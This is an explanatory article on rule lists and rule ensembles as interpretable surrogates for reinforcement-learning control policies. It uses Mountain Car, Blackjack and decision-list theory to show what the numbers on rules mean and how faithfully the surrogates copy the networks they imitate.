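# Rule lists as interpretable surrogates for neural-network control policies

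## Policies, rules and surrogates

A rule-list surrogate is a short sequence of if-then rules that imitates a neural network controlling a machine or a simulation. The network usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a network may control very well, but its behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them what it will do in a given situation. A person can read five or ten rules, check them against physics and object to a particular one. But the rules are only a copy, and much of the research on surrogates is about how good the copy is and in what sense.

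### Mountain Car

Many researchers test such methods on Mountain Car, a small control problem in which an underpowered car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The problem first appeared in Andrew Moore's 1990 PhD thesis. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documents a widely available version in Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks.

The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment. Here there are two: the position $x$, between −1.2 and 0.6, and the velocity $v$, between −0.07 and 0.07, with negative values for movement to the left. At each time step the controller picks one of three *actions*: push left ($a=0$), do not push ($a=1$) or push right ($a=2$). The simulator then computes the next state:

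$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.$$

The engine can change the car's velocity by at most 0.001 per step, and the slope by up to 0.0025. Between positions of about −0.39 and 0.39, the slope therefore slows a car climbing to the right even at full push. A car that starts at rest near the valley floor, between −0.6 and −0.4, cannot drive straight to the flag at 0.5. It has to back up the left slope first, then gather speed on the way down.

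A *policy* is a function from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The *reward* is a number that the controller receives after each step, here always −1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A car that arrives after 120 steps has a return of −120, and a car that has not arrived when the simulator stops the episode at 200 steps has a return of −200. Some authors use a discounted return, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same failed episode has a return of about −87, so readers need to know whether a reported return is discounted.

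OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines the *action value* $Q(s,a)$ as the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. In Mountain Car without discounting, it is minus the number of steps still to come. If pushing left now leads to the flag in 90 steps and pushing right leads there in 110, the two action values are −90 and −110.

### What a policy network puts out

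When the actions are discrete, as they are here, a policy network usually ends in one number per action. These numbers are *logits*, unnormalised scores, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the car is rolling left and the logits for left, no push and right are 2, 0 and 1. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The controller can draw an action at random with those probabilities, or always take the most likely action.

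A network cannot list a score for every action when actions are continuous, as in the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, which accepts any force from −1 to 1. In the common design, the network instead outputs a *mean action* $\mu(s)$, the centre of a bell curve over forces, and a standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the curve's spread. According to OpenAI, $\sigma$ may also come from a network, or it may be a free parameter that does not vary with the state. The controller computes $a = \mu(s) + \sigma z$, where $z$ is random noise. With a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a noise draw of −0.5, the force is 0.75.

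The continuous version also has a different reward. The agent receives 100 points for reaching a flag at 0.45 and loses a tenth of the squared force at every step, so returns from the continuous and discrete versions are not comparable.

Two other designs are common. A deterministic policy network outputs a single action instead of a distribution over actions. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each discrete action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate.

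### One policy in four forms

A *rule* has a condition on the state and an output, such as "if the velocity is above 0, push right". The output may be an action, a number or a formula. The states that satisfy the condition form the rule's *region*. Most conditions compare one variable with a threshold, or join several such comparisons with "and". An *oblique* condition compares a weighted sum of variables with a threshold. For example, $x + 10v > -0.6$, where $x$ is position and $v$ is velocity, divides the plane of positions and velocities along a slanted line.

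A *decision tree* arranges conditions as questions. Here is a small policy for Mountain Car, made up for illustration:

```
Is the velocity above 0?
  yes: push right
  no:  Is the position below -0.9?
         yes: push right
         no:  push left
```

The car pushes in the direction in which it is already moving, except that near the left wall it always pushes right. (An energy estimate from the equations of motion suggests that this gets the car to the flag from every permitted starting position.) Each path from the first question down to an answer becomes a rule if one joins the conditions along it with "and":

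1. If $v > 0$, push right.
2. If $v \le 0$ and $x < -0.9$, push right.
3. If $v \le 0$ and $x \ge -0.9$, push left.

The three regions cover every state and never overlap, so their order makes no difference and they form an *unordered rule set*. Some unordered sets have overlapping regions, and then the designer needs a way to settle conflicts, such as a vote.

A *decision list*, or *rule list*, settles conflicts by order. The controller goes down the list and obeys the first rule whose condition holds. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined it as a sequence of pairs $(f_1,v_1),\dots,(f_r,v_r)$ in which each $f_j$ is a condition, each $v_j$ an output and the last condition is always true. The output for a state is the $v_j$ with the smallest $j$ for which $f_j$ holds. The final pair is the *default rule*, and it guarantees that every state gets an answer. Rivest worked with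 true-or-false variables and outputs of 0 or 1, but the definition carries over to thresholds and actions. The same policy as a decision list is shorter than the unordered set:

1. If $v > 0$, push right.
2. Otherwise, if $x < -0.9$, push right.
3. Otherwise, push left.

The second rule no longer has a velocity condition, because any car with positive velocity has already matched the first rule. Rivest described the structure as a general pattern with exceptions, in which the exceptions come before the general pattern.

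This brevity has a cost for the reader, who cannot interpret a rule without the ones above it. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, print a Mountain Car list with five rules and a default:

```
if v > 0:                           push right
else if 0.30 < x < 0.60, v > -0.07: push left
else if x > 0.30:                   push right
else if x < 0.60:                   push left
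else if v > -0.03:                  push right
else:                               push left
```

A state that gets past the third rule has a position of at most 0.30, and the fourth rule catches every position below 0.60, so the fifth rule and the default can never apply. Short of the flag, the third rule applies only to a car rolling left at exactly the speed limit. The remaining rules amount to "push right if moving right, otherwise push left". That is a sensible policy, and *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) found that a force along the car's velocity is enough to reach the top. But a reader who took the six lines one at a time would think the controller was much more complicated. Segal and Etzioni (1994), in *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules*, raised a related problem for learning algorithms: even when an algorithm learns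 rules separately, they can be evaluated only together.

In a *rule ensemble*, every rule whose condition holds adds its number to a total. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, derive simple rules from data and then fit their weights by a regression that penalises large weights. The prediction has the form

$$F(s) = a_0 + \sum_m a_m r_m(s),$$

where $r_m(s)$ is 1 if rule $m$'s condition holds and 0 if it does not. For the made-up policy one could start from −1, add 2 if $v > 0$, add 2 if $x < -0.9$, and push right whenever the total is positive. In a state where both conditions hold the total is 3, and both rules share in the decision. In the decision list the first rule alone would account for it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, use ensembles of this kind as policies in their own right.

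This literature uses terms loosely. "Rule list" can mean an ordered list in which the first matching rule decides, or a list of equations with one for each action. *ReShap* (2026), for instance, has tables of linear equations that give each action its own weighted sum of the state variables, and the order of the equations does not matter. "Policy tree" is also ambiguous. The branches of a decision tree are conditions on the present state, but in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) they are possible sequences of future actions.

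### Copying a network or learning from reward

A *surrogate* is a simpler model fitted to imitate an existing one. To build one for a policy network, researchers let the network control the system, record the states that come up and the network's output in each, and fit rules that reproduce those outputs. Some methods also generate new states. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) groups the recorded states into clusters, samples new states near the cluster centres and computes the network's action in each. It then divides the state space by oblique conditions and, in every region, fits a linear formula to the network's actions, without using reward.

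One can also search for good rules directly, without a network. Shahnazari and colleagues start with 200 random rule lists, run each for five episodes, and score it by its average return minus a penalty for each condition. They produce the next generation by making random changes to the best quarter and exchanging rules among them. The resulting controller is readable, but it provides no information about any particular network because the search doesn't use one.

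Which approach is better depends on the purpose. An engineer who needs a simple controller for a simple task may do well to learn the rules from reward. On Mountain Car, *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* compared formulas from a direct search with formulas that imitated a network, and the direct ones were slightly better on average at every level of complexity. An engineer who wants to understand a network already in service needs a surrogate, but the explanation then describes the approximation and not the original policy, as Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

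The idea comes from classification. Rivest introduced decision lists in 1987 and showed that an algorithm can learn them efficiently from examples if the conditions are short. In the 1990s researchers began to extract rules from trained neural networks, mostly classifiers. Work on copying deep reinforcement learning policies increased around 2018. Milani and colleagues describe three methods from that year. VIPER fits decision trees, PIRL searches for short programs, and a third method grows trees with linear models at their leaves. The paper on the third, *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018), includes rules for Mountain Car that give the average value of each of the three actions in each region of positions and velocities. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) adapted CN2, an older algorithm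 for learning decision lists, to the same purpose.

Rules are still uncommon as policy surrogates. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works up to 2024 that fit an interpretable surrogate to a policy, of which 17 use decision trees and 2 use rules. Since each path through a decision tree is a rule, much of the evidence on trees is also relevant to rules.

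### Fidelity and performance

*Fidelity* measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of states. For discrete actions, it is usually the percentage of states where both choose the same action. For continuous actions, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use an error such as the mean squared difference between the two actions. Measured fidelity depends a good deal on which states are chosen. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports agreement over an even grid with 100 steps along each state variable. In Mountain Car, such a grid has 10,000 points, many of which combine positions and velocities that a competent controller rarely or never reaches.

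*Performance* is the return that the surrogate earns when it controls the system itself. Fidelity does not determine performance, because a wrong action has no effect in a state that never comes up but may ruin the whole episode at a critical moment. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020), a Mountain Car surrogate disagreed with its network in about 8.1% of states and still reached the flag in 99.8% of episodes.

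Other copies lost more performance. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an average return of −84.73 for a Mountain Car network, and −108.06 and −143.86 for programs that two versions of its search copied from the network. Only the first program beats −110, the usual threshold for solving the task. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure performance as the surrogate's return divided by the network's, with 1 as the ideal. On this measure, the two programs score about 1.28 and 1.70. Returns in this version of Mountain Car are negative, so a higher ratio means a worse controller.

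## What the number attached to a rule means

A surrogate for a Mountain Car network might contain the rule "if $v > 0$, output 0.8". The 0.8 could be any of three quantities, depending on the network the engineer copied. If the network has softmax outputs, 0.8 is a logit for one of the actions, a unitless score that is meaningful only relative to the other actions' scores. If the network has continuous actions, 0.8 is a mean action, here a force. If the network is a DQN, 0.8 is an action value, which is a prediction of return, and it must be wrong because every return in the discrete version of the task is negative.

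The phrase "action value" is also ambiguous. In reinforcement learning it normally means $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* uses it this way, for numbers that indicate the quality of alternative actions. The rules from linear model U-trees also predict returns. But the work on MAGNets, a method whose rules output equations, uses "action values" for the control outputs. A steering angle of 3 degrees and an expected return of 3 points could therefore both be called "an action value of 3". Readers can usually tell which meaning is intended from the unit.

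### Only differences between logits matter

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

For the car rolling left, logits of 102, 100 and 101 would give the same probabilities as 2, 0 and 1. The difference between two logits does have a meaning. It is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

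$$z_i - z_j = \ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}.$$

A difference of 1 makes one action about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a difference of 4 makes it about 55 times as likely.

The constant can change from one state to the next, so a reader cannot compare the logits of the same action in two rules. Suppose the logits for left and right are 5 and 6 in one rule, and 3 and 1 in another. Left has a higher logit in the first rule, but it is the more likely action only in the second.

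The constant can also make the fitting algorithm choose a worse surrogate. Take a state in which the network's logits for left, no push and right are 7, 5 and 6. A surrogate with logits of 2, 0 and 1 reproduces the policy exactly, yet its squared error is 75. A surrogate with 6.4, 5 and 6.5 has a squared error of only 0.61, but its highest logit is for right, while the network's is for left. One remedy is to subtract each state's average logit from the logits in that state before fitting. The logits of the network and the first surrogate then both become 1, −1 and 0.

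### When logits track expected returns

In one important case, differences between logits do measure differences in return. Some training methods add a bonus to the reward for keeping the policy random, so that the controller goes on trying alternatives. The bonus is a weight $T$, often called the temperature, times the policy's *entropy*, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. In a given state, the best policy maximises

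$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; T\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

over all sets of probabilities that add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ must equal the same constant $\lambda$, since otherwise one could do better by moving a little probability from one action to another. So for every action

$$Q(s,a) - T\ln\pi(a) - T = \lambda.$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/T}}.$$

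The expression being maximised is concave, so there is no other maximum. This policy is a softmax of $Q/T$, and since softmax ignores constants, the logits must be

$$z_a = \frac{Q(s,a)}{T} + b(s),$$

where $b(s)$ may be any number that depends only on the state. Subtracting one logit from another removes it:

$$z_i - z_j = \frac{Q(s,i)-Q(s,j)}{T}.$$

In the earlier example, the action values are −90 for pushing left and −110 for pushing right. With $T = 20$, the logits differ by 1, and the controller chooses left over right with odds of 2.7 to 1. With $T = 5$, they differ by 4. An engineer who knows $T$ can calculate from either difference that pushing left has a value 20 points higher. She still cannot tell whether the two values are −90 and −110 or −900 and −920, because she doesn't know $b(s)$.

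The result holds only if $Q$ is the action value under the best policy for the objective with the entropy bonus, and $Q$ must count the entropy bonuses of later steps as well as the rewards. A trained network only approximates that policy. The argument does not apply to training without an entropy bonus.

### Why ordinary policy gradients break the link

Many policy networks come from policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's weights to raise the expected return. Sutton and Barto, in the chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, call the scores such a policy gives to actions *action preferences*. They write that preferences "do not approach specific values", unlike estimates of action values, which settle at the true values and so differ by finite amounts. If one action is best in a state, by a small or large margin, training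 pushes its preference infinitely far above the others, as long as the network can represent such a gap.

One can see this in the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE. After each episode it changes the weights in proportion to the return and to the gradient of the log-probability of each action taken. Consider a state with its own two logits, for left and right, which no other state shares. Averaged over the actions the controller might take, one visit changes the gap $d = z_L - z_R$ by

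$$\Delta d = 2\alpha\, p_L\, p_R\,\bigl(Q_L - Q_R\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. If left is better, the change is always positive. The gap therefore never stops growing, although it grows more and more slowly as $p_R$ approaches zero. If the logits start out equal, the steps are small and the action values stay fixed, then after $n$ visits the gap approximately satisfies

$$e^{d} + 2d - e^{-d} = 2\alpha\, n\,\bigl(Q_L - Q_R\bigr).$$

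The logit gap depends on the number of visits and the difference in action value only through their product. Suppose left is worth 20 points more in one state, which the controller visits 100 times, and 2 points more in another, which it visits 1,000 times. With a step size of 0.01, both states end up with a logit gap of about 3.5. A large gap may therefore mean that the choice matters or only that the state is common. Real networks share weights between states, which complicates this relation further.

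Small gaps are also hard to interpret. In a state that rarely came up in training, the network can output nearly equal logits even though one action is much better. Any method that treats near-equal probabilities as a sign of equally good actions can therefore be wrong about such states.

In other tasks, the logits should differ even though neither action is better on average. Sutton and Barto describe a corridor of three squares with a goal at the right-hand end and a reward of −1 per step. In the middle square the controls are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left, and the agent cannot tell the squares apart. A policy has an expected return of about −44 if it goes right 95% of the time and about −82 if it goes left 95% of the time. The best policy goes right with a probability of about 0.59, which gives an expected return of about −11.6, and its two logits differ by about 0.35.

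Slightly raising or lowering that probability would bring no improvement. This means that right and left have equal action values when averaged over the squares, weighted by how often the agent is in each. An engineer would therefore be wrong to read 0.35 as an advantage in return.

### Which numbers to copy

Training a surrogate to match the action values a DQN outputs is a poor way to copy the DQN's behaviour. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) compared three targets for training new networks to imitate DQNs that played Atari games.

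One set of students learned the DQN's action values by minimising the squared error. Another learned only which action had the highest value. For the rest, the researchers divided the DQN's action values by a temperature of 0.01, applied softmax to get probabilities, and minimised the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between teacher and student. This divergence, $\sum_a p_a \ln(p_a/q_a)$, is zero when the student's probabilities $q$ equal the teacher's probabilities $p$ and positive otherwise. The students had the same architecture as their teachers, and each game began from a position a human expert had reached. The scores below are percentages of the teacher's score.

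| Target | Breakout | Freeway | Pong | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 33.9 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 122.2 |
| Best action only | 77.6 | 101.4 | 94.9 | 147.6 |
| Softmax of action values | 94.7 | 103.5 | 100.9 | 155.0 |

Students that copied the action values did worst in all four games, even though training reduced their squared error. Rusu and colleagues explain that the best action's value is often only slightly higher than the others, because one move in a fast game rarely changes the total return much. Suppose the teacher's values for two actions are 20.00 and 19.98. A student that outputs 19.98 and 20.00 has a squared error of 0.0008 and chooses the wrong action.

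Dividing by 0.01 turns the difference of 0.02 into a difference of 2 in the logits, so the better action gets a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.505. When researchers distil classifiers, they usually raise the temperature to make the teacher's probabilities less extreme. Here the teacher's outputs were returns, and the researchers had to make the probabilities more extreme instead.

Copying only the best action also has a weakness. It can amplify the noise in an imperfect teacher because it treats only one action as correct in each state, even where two are practically equal.

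The softmax targets have the same form as the policy with an entropy bonus and $T = 0.01$. A student trained on them outputs logits rather than predictions of return. The experiment used network students and a small sample of four games, but a rule learner that copies a DQN has the same choice of targets. If the goal is to reproduce the DQN's actions, low error on the action values is weak evidence of success. The softmax targets are unsuitable if the reader wants to know how much return is at stake in a state, because they discard the level of return.

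### One number for many states

A rule with a constant output gives the same answer everywhere in its region, so the fitting algorithm has to combine the network's outputs for different states. How it combines them can change the action. Suppose a region has three equally common states and two actions, with left-minus-right logits of 4, −1.2 and −1.2. The probabilities of left are then 0.98, 0.23 and 0.23. The mean logit is 0.53, which favors left, but the mean probability of left is 0.48, which favors right.

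| What the rule uses | Result | Action | What this choice minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit difference | 0.53 | Left | Squared error in the logit difference |
| Mean probability of left | 0.48 | Right | Divergence of the rule's probabilities from the network's |
| Majority vote | 1 of 3 for left | Right | Number of states with a different action |

Each result is the best constant for the measure in the last column. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best constant also depends on the direction. With the network's probabilities as $p$ and the rule's as $q$, it is 0.48, the mean probability. With the roles exchanged, it is 0.63, the probability that corresponds to the mean logit, and the rule goes left.

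The one strong preference dominates the mean logit because logits have no upper limit. It has less influence on the mean probability, since the probability of left cannot exceed 1, and in a vote it counts no more than the others. If the first state were twice as common as each of the others, the mean probability of left would rise to 0.61, and averaging probabilities would also choose left.

Determining which action is better requires the action values. Suppose that left is worth 10 points more than right in the first state, and right is worth 2 points more than left in each of the other two. A controller that must take the same action in all three states, and follows the network afterwards, gains an average of $(10 - 2 - 2)/3 = 2$ points by going left rather than right. If left is instead worth only 1 point more in the first state, the average is $(1 - 2 - 2)/3 = -1$, and right is better.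 In both cases, the network gives the better action in each state the higher logit, so its logits are consistent with either case.

The mean logit gives the right answer if the logits come from the optimal policy with an entropy bonus. The differences in action value are then $4T$, $-1.2T$ and $-1.2T$, which average $0.53T$, so left is better for any positive $T$. Preferences learned by an ordinary policy gradient don't guarantee this. The 4 may be large only because the controller visited that state often during training.

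### Averaging continuous actions

Mean actions are easier to interpret because they have a unit. A force of 0.8 is the same force in every state, and a rule that replaces forces of 0.7 and 0.8 with their mean, 0.75, seldom does harm. Averaging becomes a problem when a region contains states that require opposite actions.

When a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road, the network might steer 20 degrees left if the car is slightly left of the obstacle's centre and 20 degrees right if it is slightly right. If a rule covers both positions and they are equally common, the constant with the lowest squared error is 0 degrees. A car following this rule would drive straight into the obstacle, although the network never steers straight in either position.

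Two rules, split at the obstacle's centre, would solve this problem. If the rule list has no room for a second rule, the designer can choose one of the two actions that the network actually takes. Swerving left from slightly right of the centre requires a little more steering, but it may still avoid the collision. However, always swerving left has a higher average squared error (800) than driving straight on (400).

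The spread of the actions in a region gives some warning. If a network's distribution in each state has mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, the variance of its actions over the whole region is

$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = \operatorname{E}\bigl[\sigma(s)^2\bigr] + \operatorname{Var}\bigl[\mu(s)\bigr].$$

If the mean steering angles in two states are −20 and 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees in each, the total variance is $4 + 400$, which gives a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. Almost all of the variance comes from the difference between the states. A reader who sees only "steer 0 degrees" will think the policy barely steers in either state. If the author also prints the spread of the means, the reader can see that the policy steers very differently in the two states.

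The same thing can happen within one state. Some policies have an action distribution with two peaks, one for each way round the obstacle, and its mean lies between them. The usual bell curve has a single peak at its mean, so its mean is also the most likely action.

Limits on the motor add a smaller complication. Suppose a controller outputs forces of 3 and −0.5 in two states, and the simulator clips every force to the range from −1 to 1. Averaging the controller's outputs gives 1.25, which the simulator clips to 1, the maximum force. Averaging the clipped forces that reach the motor, 1 and −0.5, gives 0.25.

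### Rules that predict return

In some systems, the number on a rule is a prediction of return. A well-known example is XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995. XCS is a *learning classifier system*, a type of system that learns a set of rules, called classifiers, from reward. Each rule has a condition, an action and a *payoff prediction*. In a task with many steps, XCS moves the prediction towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so the prediction estimates an action value.

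Several rules for the same action can match a state. XCS then takes a weighted average of their predictions:

$$P(s,a) = \frac{\sum_m F_m\, p_m}{\sum_m F_m},$$

where $p_m$ is the payoff prediction of rule $m$ and $F_m$ its *fitness*, a measure of how accurate its predictions have been compared with those of competing rules. If two rules for pushing left predict −80 and −100 and have fitnesses of 0.6 and 0.2, the estimate for pushing left is −85.

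A reader can therefore interpret each rule by itself. In Mountain Car without discounting, a prediction of −80 for pushing left means about 80 more steps to the goal. The prediction is an average over the states the rule covers, so a rule that covers equal numbers of states with returns of −40 and −120 will also predict about −80. But such a rule makes large errors, which give it low fitness. It then has little weight when the rules' predictions are averaged, and it tends to disappear from the population.

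Yang and colleagues also use rules to estimate action values, in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, but they add the rules' numbers together. Each action has its own ensemble:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k_a} \beta_{a,i}\,\phi_{a,i}(s).$$

Here $\phi_{a,i}(s)$ is 1 if rule $i$ for action $a$ applies and 0 if it doesn't, $\beta_{a,i}$ is the rule's number, and $k_a$ is the number of rules for that action. The agent computes the total for each action and takes the action with the largest total.

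Training follows the pattern of a DQN. The agent stores its experience, samples steps from it, and computes a target for each one. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, as estimated by an older copy of the ensembles. The agent then fits each action's ensemble to the targets from the steps where it took that action.

The method chooses rules with a technique that Yang, Le Bodic and colleagues (2024) developed for ordinary prediction tasks in *Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*. The technique adds rules one at a time. For each candidate condition, it removes the part that existing rules can already express and measures how well the rest aligns with the remaining error. After each addition, it refits the numbers on all the rules. During reinforcement learning, the agent also keeps replacing rules by dropping the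 one whose number is closest to zero, refitting the others, adding a new rule and refitting again.

Because of this refitting, the number on a rule depends on which other rules are in the ensemble. Suppose an action has a return of −100 in one state and −60 in another. A single rule that covers both states gets −80. If the algorithm adds a second rule that covers only the better state, the first changes to −100 and the second gets +40. The +40 is a correction to the first rule's number, not a return, since both returns are negative.

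### How well the ensembles performed

With 10 rules per action, the ensembles averaged −147.65 on Mountain Car over 10 runs, compared with −147.51 for a DQN and −148.99 for a Q-table, which stores a separate value for every combination of state and action. These differences are small relative to the standard deviations of around 10, so the experiment does not show that any of these methods is better than the others. Yang and colleagues nevertheless list Mountain Car among the tasks in which their method outperformed the benchmarks, even though the DQN's average was slightly better. All three methods fell well short of the −110 threshold.

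The ensembles, the DQN and the Q-table all scored −13.00 on a cliff-walking task. In Taxi, where the agent collects a passenger and delivers them to a destination on a grid, the ensembles scored −21.49, against 3.27 for the DQN and 10.60 for the Q-table. PPO, a common policy-gradient method, did worse than the ensembles, scoring −64.14. Yang and colleagues attribute the ensembles' poor result in Taxi to the fixed number of rules, which limits the strategies an ensemble can express.

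More rules did not always help. In Mountain Car, the researchers tried between 5 and 50 rules per action. The average return was highest with 10 rules per action, but the car reached the flag most often with 50. They suggest that large ensembles overfit, and that a varied policy with 50 rules may reach the flag more reliably but waste movements on the way.

Predicting return also takes more rules than choosing an action. Sutton and Barto note that in some problems the policy is a simpler function than the action values, and Mountain Car is probably one of them. "Push in the direction of travel, except near the left wall" is a complete policy in three rules. The number of steps to the flag varies with almost every change in position and velocity, and the ensembles use up to 30 rules to approximate it for three actions.

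### Adding up a hand of Blackjack

Yang and colleagues present their ensembles as easy to interpret and explain several rules individually. For Blackjack, they describe a positive number as encouragement to take an action and a negative number as a reason to avoid it. A reader can test these explanations by adding up the numbers attached to all the rules that apply to a particular hand.

In the Blackjack task, the agent either sticks with its cards or hits (takes another card). It receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In one example state, the agent has a total of 20 and no usable ace (an ace that can count as 11 without taking the total over 21), and the dealer shows a 10.

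Two of the rules for sticking certainly apply. One adds 0.349 if the player has at least 20, and the other subtracts 0.538 if the dealer shows 9 or more and the player has between 8 and 20. Their sum is −0.189. For hitting, a rule subtracts 0.769 if the player has at least 17 and no usable ace.

Four more rules for sticking, with numbers of 0.201, 0.342, −0.044 and −0.262, have thresholds whose direction the paper's discussion does not state, and so does one rule for hitting, with −0.072. The other rules do not match this hand. The decision is the same whichever of the five apply:

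| Action | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Stick | −0.495 | 0.354 |
| Hit | −0.841 | −0.769 |

The agent sticks, which is the sensible play. Yet Yang and colleagues describe the rule with −0.538 as discouraging the player from sticking, because the dealer's card is strong. On this hand the rule lowers the total for sticking, but not by nearly enough to change the decision. The number is also implausible as an estimate of the return from sticking, since a player who sticks on 20 against a 10 wins considerably more often than they lose.

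The same rule applies to a 20 with a usable ace, where its effect may differ. No rule for hitting matches that hand against a 10, and the formula has no constant term, so the total for hitting is exactly 0. The agent therefore hits if the total for sticking is negative. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent may do better to hit here, but whether it hits depends on the four uncertain rules. The −0.538 is the same in both hands, and the reader cannot predict from it alone what the agent will do in either.

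The paper gives two different numbers for the rule for hitting with a total of 14 or less when the dealer shows 3 to 7. The discussion gives +1.107 and describes it as encouragement to hit, but the chart of the rules shows 0.107. Even with the larger number, a reader would have to add up the rules for sticking to know the decision.

### The same test on Mountain Car

Several rules in the Mountain Car ensembles have positive numbers, such as +3.124 for pushing left when the position is at least −0.346. Yang and colleagues interpret this as support for moving left to set up a later push to the right. The number cannot be a return, because the agent loses a point at every step. It may not indicate a preference for left either. If all three actions had a similar bonus in this region, the bonus would only mean that the region is a good place to be. It would not change the decision, because softmax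 depends only on the differences between the actions' totals.

For example, one rule for pushing left subtracts 8.350 when the velocity is between about −0.006 and 0.009. According to Yang and colleagues, it discourages pushing left when the car has moderate forward velocity, but it also applies when the car is stationary or rolling slowly to the left. A rule for not pushing subtracts 5.777 when the velocity is between −0.007 and 0.007. Where both rules apply, both actions lose at least 5.777, perhaps because a slow car has a long way to go whatever it does. Of these reductions, only the extra 2.573 subtracted for pushing left affects the choice between the two actions.

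One explanation passes the test. A rule subtracts 28.2 from the total for pushing right whenever the velocity is zero or negative, and Yang and colleagues interpret it as a warning against pushing right while the car is rolling left. The positive numbers for pushing right in the rules they print add up to 8.118, so even if all of those rules applied at once, the total would be at most −20.082. The negative numbers for pushing left add up to −18.389, so its total can never be lower than that. Pushing left therefore has the higher total in every state where the car is not moving right, and the agent never pushes right in those states.

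In any additive ensemble, a rule can exclude an action by itself only if the size of its number exceeds the most that the remaining rules could add in the opposite direction. The rule with −28.2 meets this condition, but the Blackjack rule with −0.538 does not.

The same kind of rule can also be used to choose actions. *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule ensemble as the *actor*, which chooses actions, and a neural network as the *critic*, which estimates returns. The numbers attached to these rules serve to select actions, so their totals need not predict return.

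## What rules can and cannot represent

A surrogate can differ from its network because the fitting algorithm chose poor rules, or because no rule list of the permitted form could match the network more closely. Proofs and short calculations show when the second reason applies.

### Rivest's theorem

Take a car that should brake if the road is icy and the car is fast, or if the road is blocked and the obstacle is near. As a decision list, the policy is:

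1. If icy and fast, brake.
2. Otherwise, if blocked and near, brake.
3. Otherwise, drive on.

The condition for braking is an "or" of "ands", with two conditions in each "and". Logicians call this form 2-DNF (disjunctive normal form). The condition for driving on, "(not icy or not fast) and (not blocked or not near)", is an "and" of "ors", or 2-CNF (conjunctive normal form).

Rivest proved that rule lists with at most $k$ conditions per rule can express every function in $k$-DNF or $k$-CNF. A $k$-DNF formula becomes a list with one rule for each "and" term, all with output 1, and a default output of 0. The negation of a $k$-CNF formula is in $k$-DNF, so swapping the outputs of the negation's list gives a list for the original formula. These lists can also express every decision tree of depth $k$, because each path has at most $k$ conditions and becomes one rule. The argument for trees works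 with any number of actions.

The reverse is false: some lists have no equivalent in the other forms with the same $k$. Rivest's proof of this relied on an incorrect claim, but the theorem stands. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, gave a counterexample to the claim and proved a stronger result. Their function is easiest to picture as a machine that should run if an override switch is on or all nine of its sensors read "clear", but not both. A list can express this as follows:

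- For each sensor: if the override is on and this sensor is not clear, run (nine rules).
- For each sensor: if this sensor is not clear, stop (nine rules).
- If the override is on, stop.
- Otherwise, run.

None of these 20 rules has more than two conditions. When the override is off and every sensor is clear, the machine runs, but changing any one of the ten inputs would stop it. A decision tree must therefore test all ten inputs on the path for that state, and an unordered set of rules for "run" needs a rule with ten conditions.

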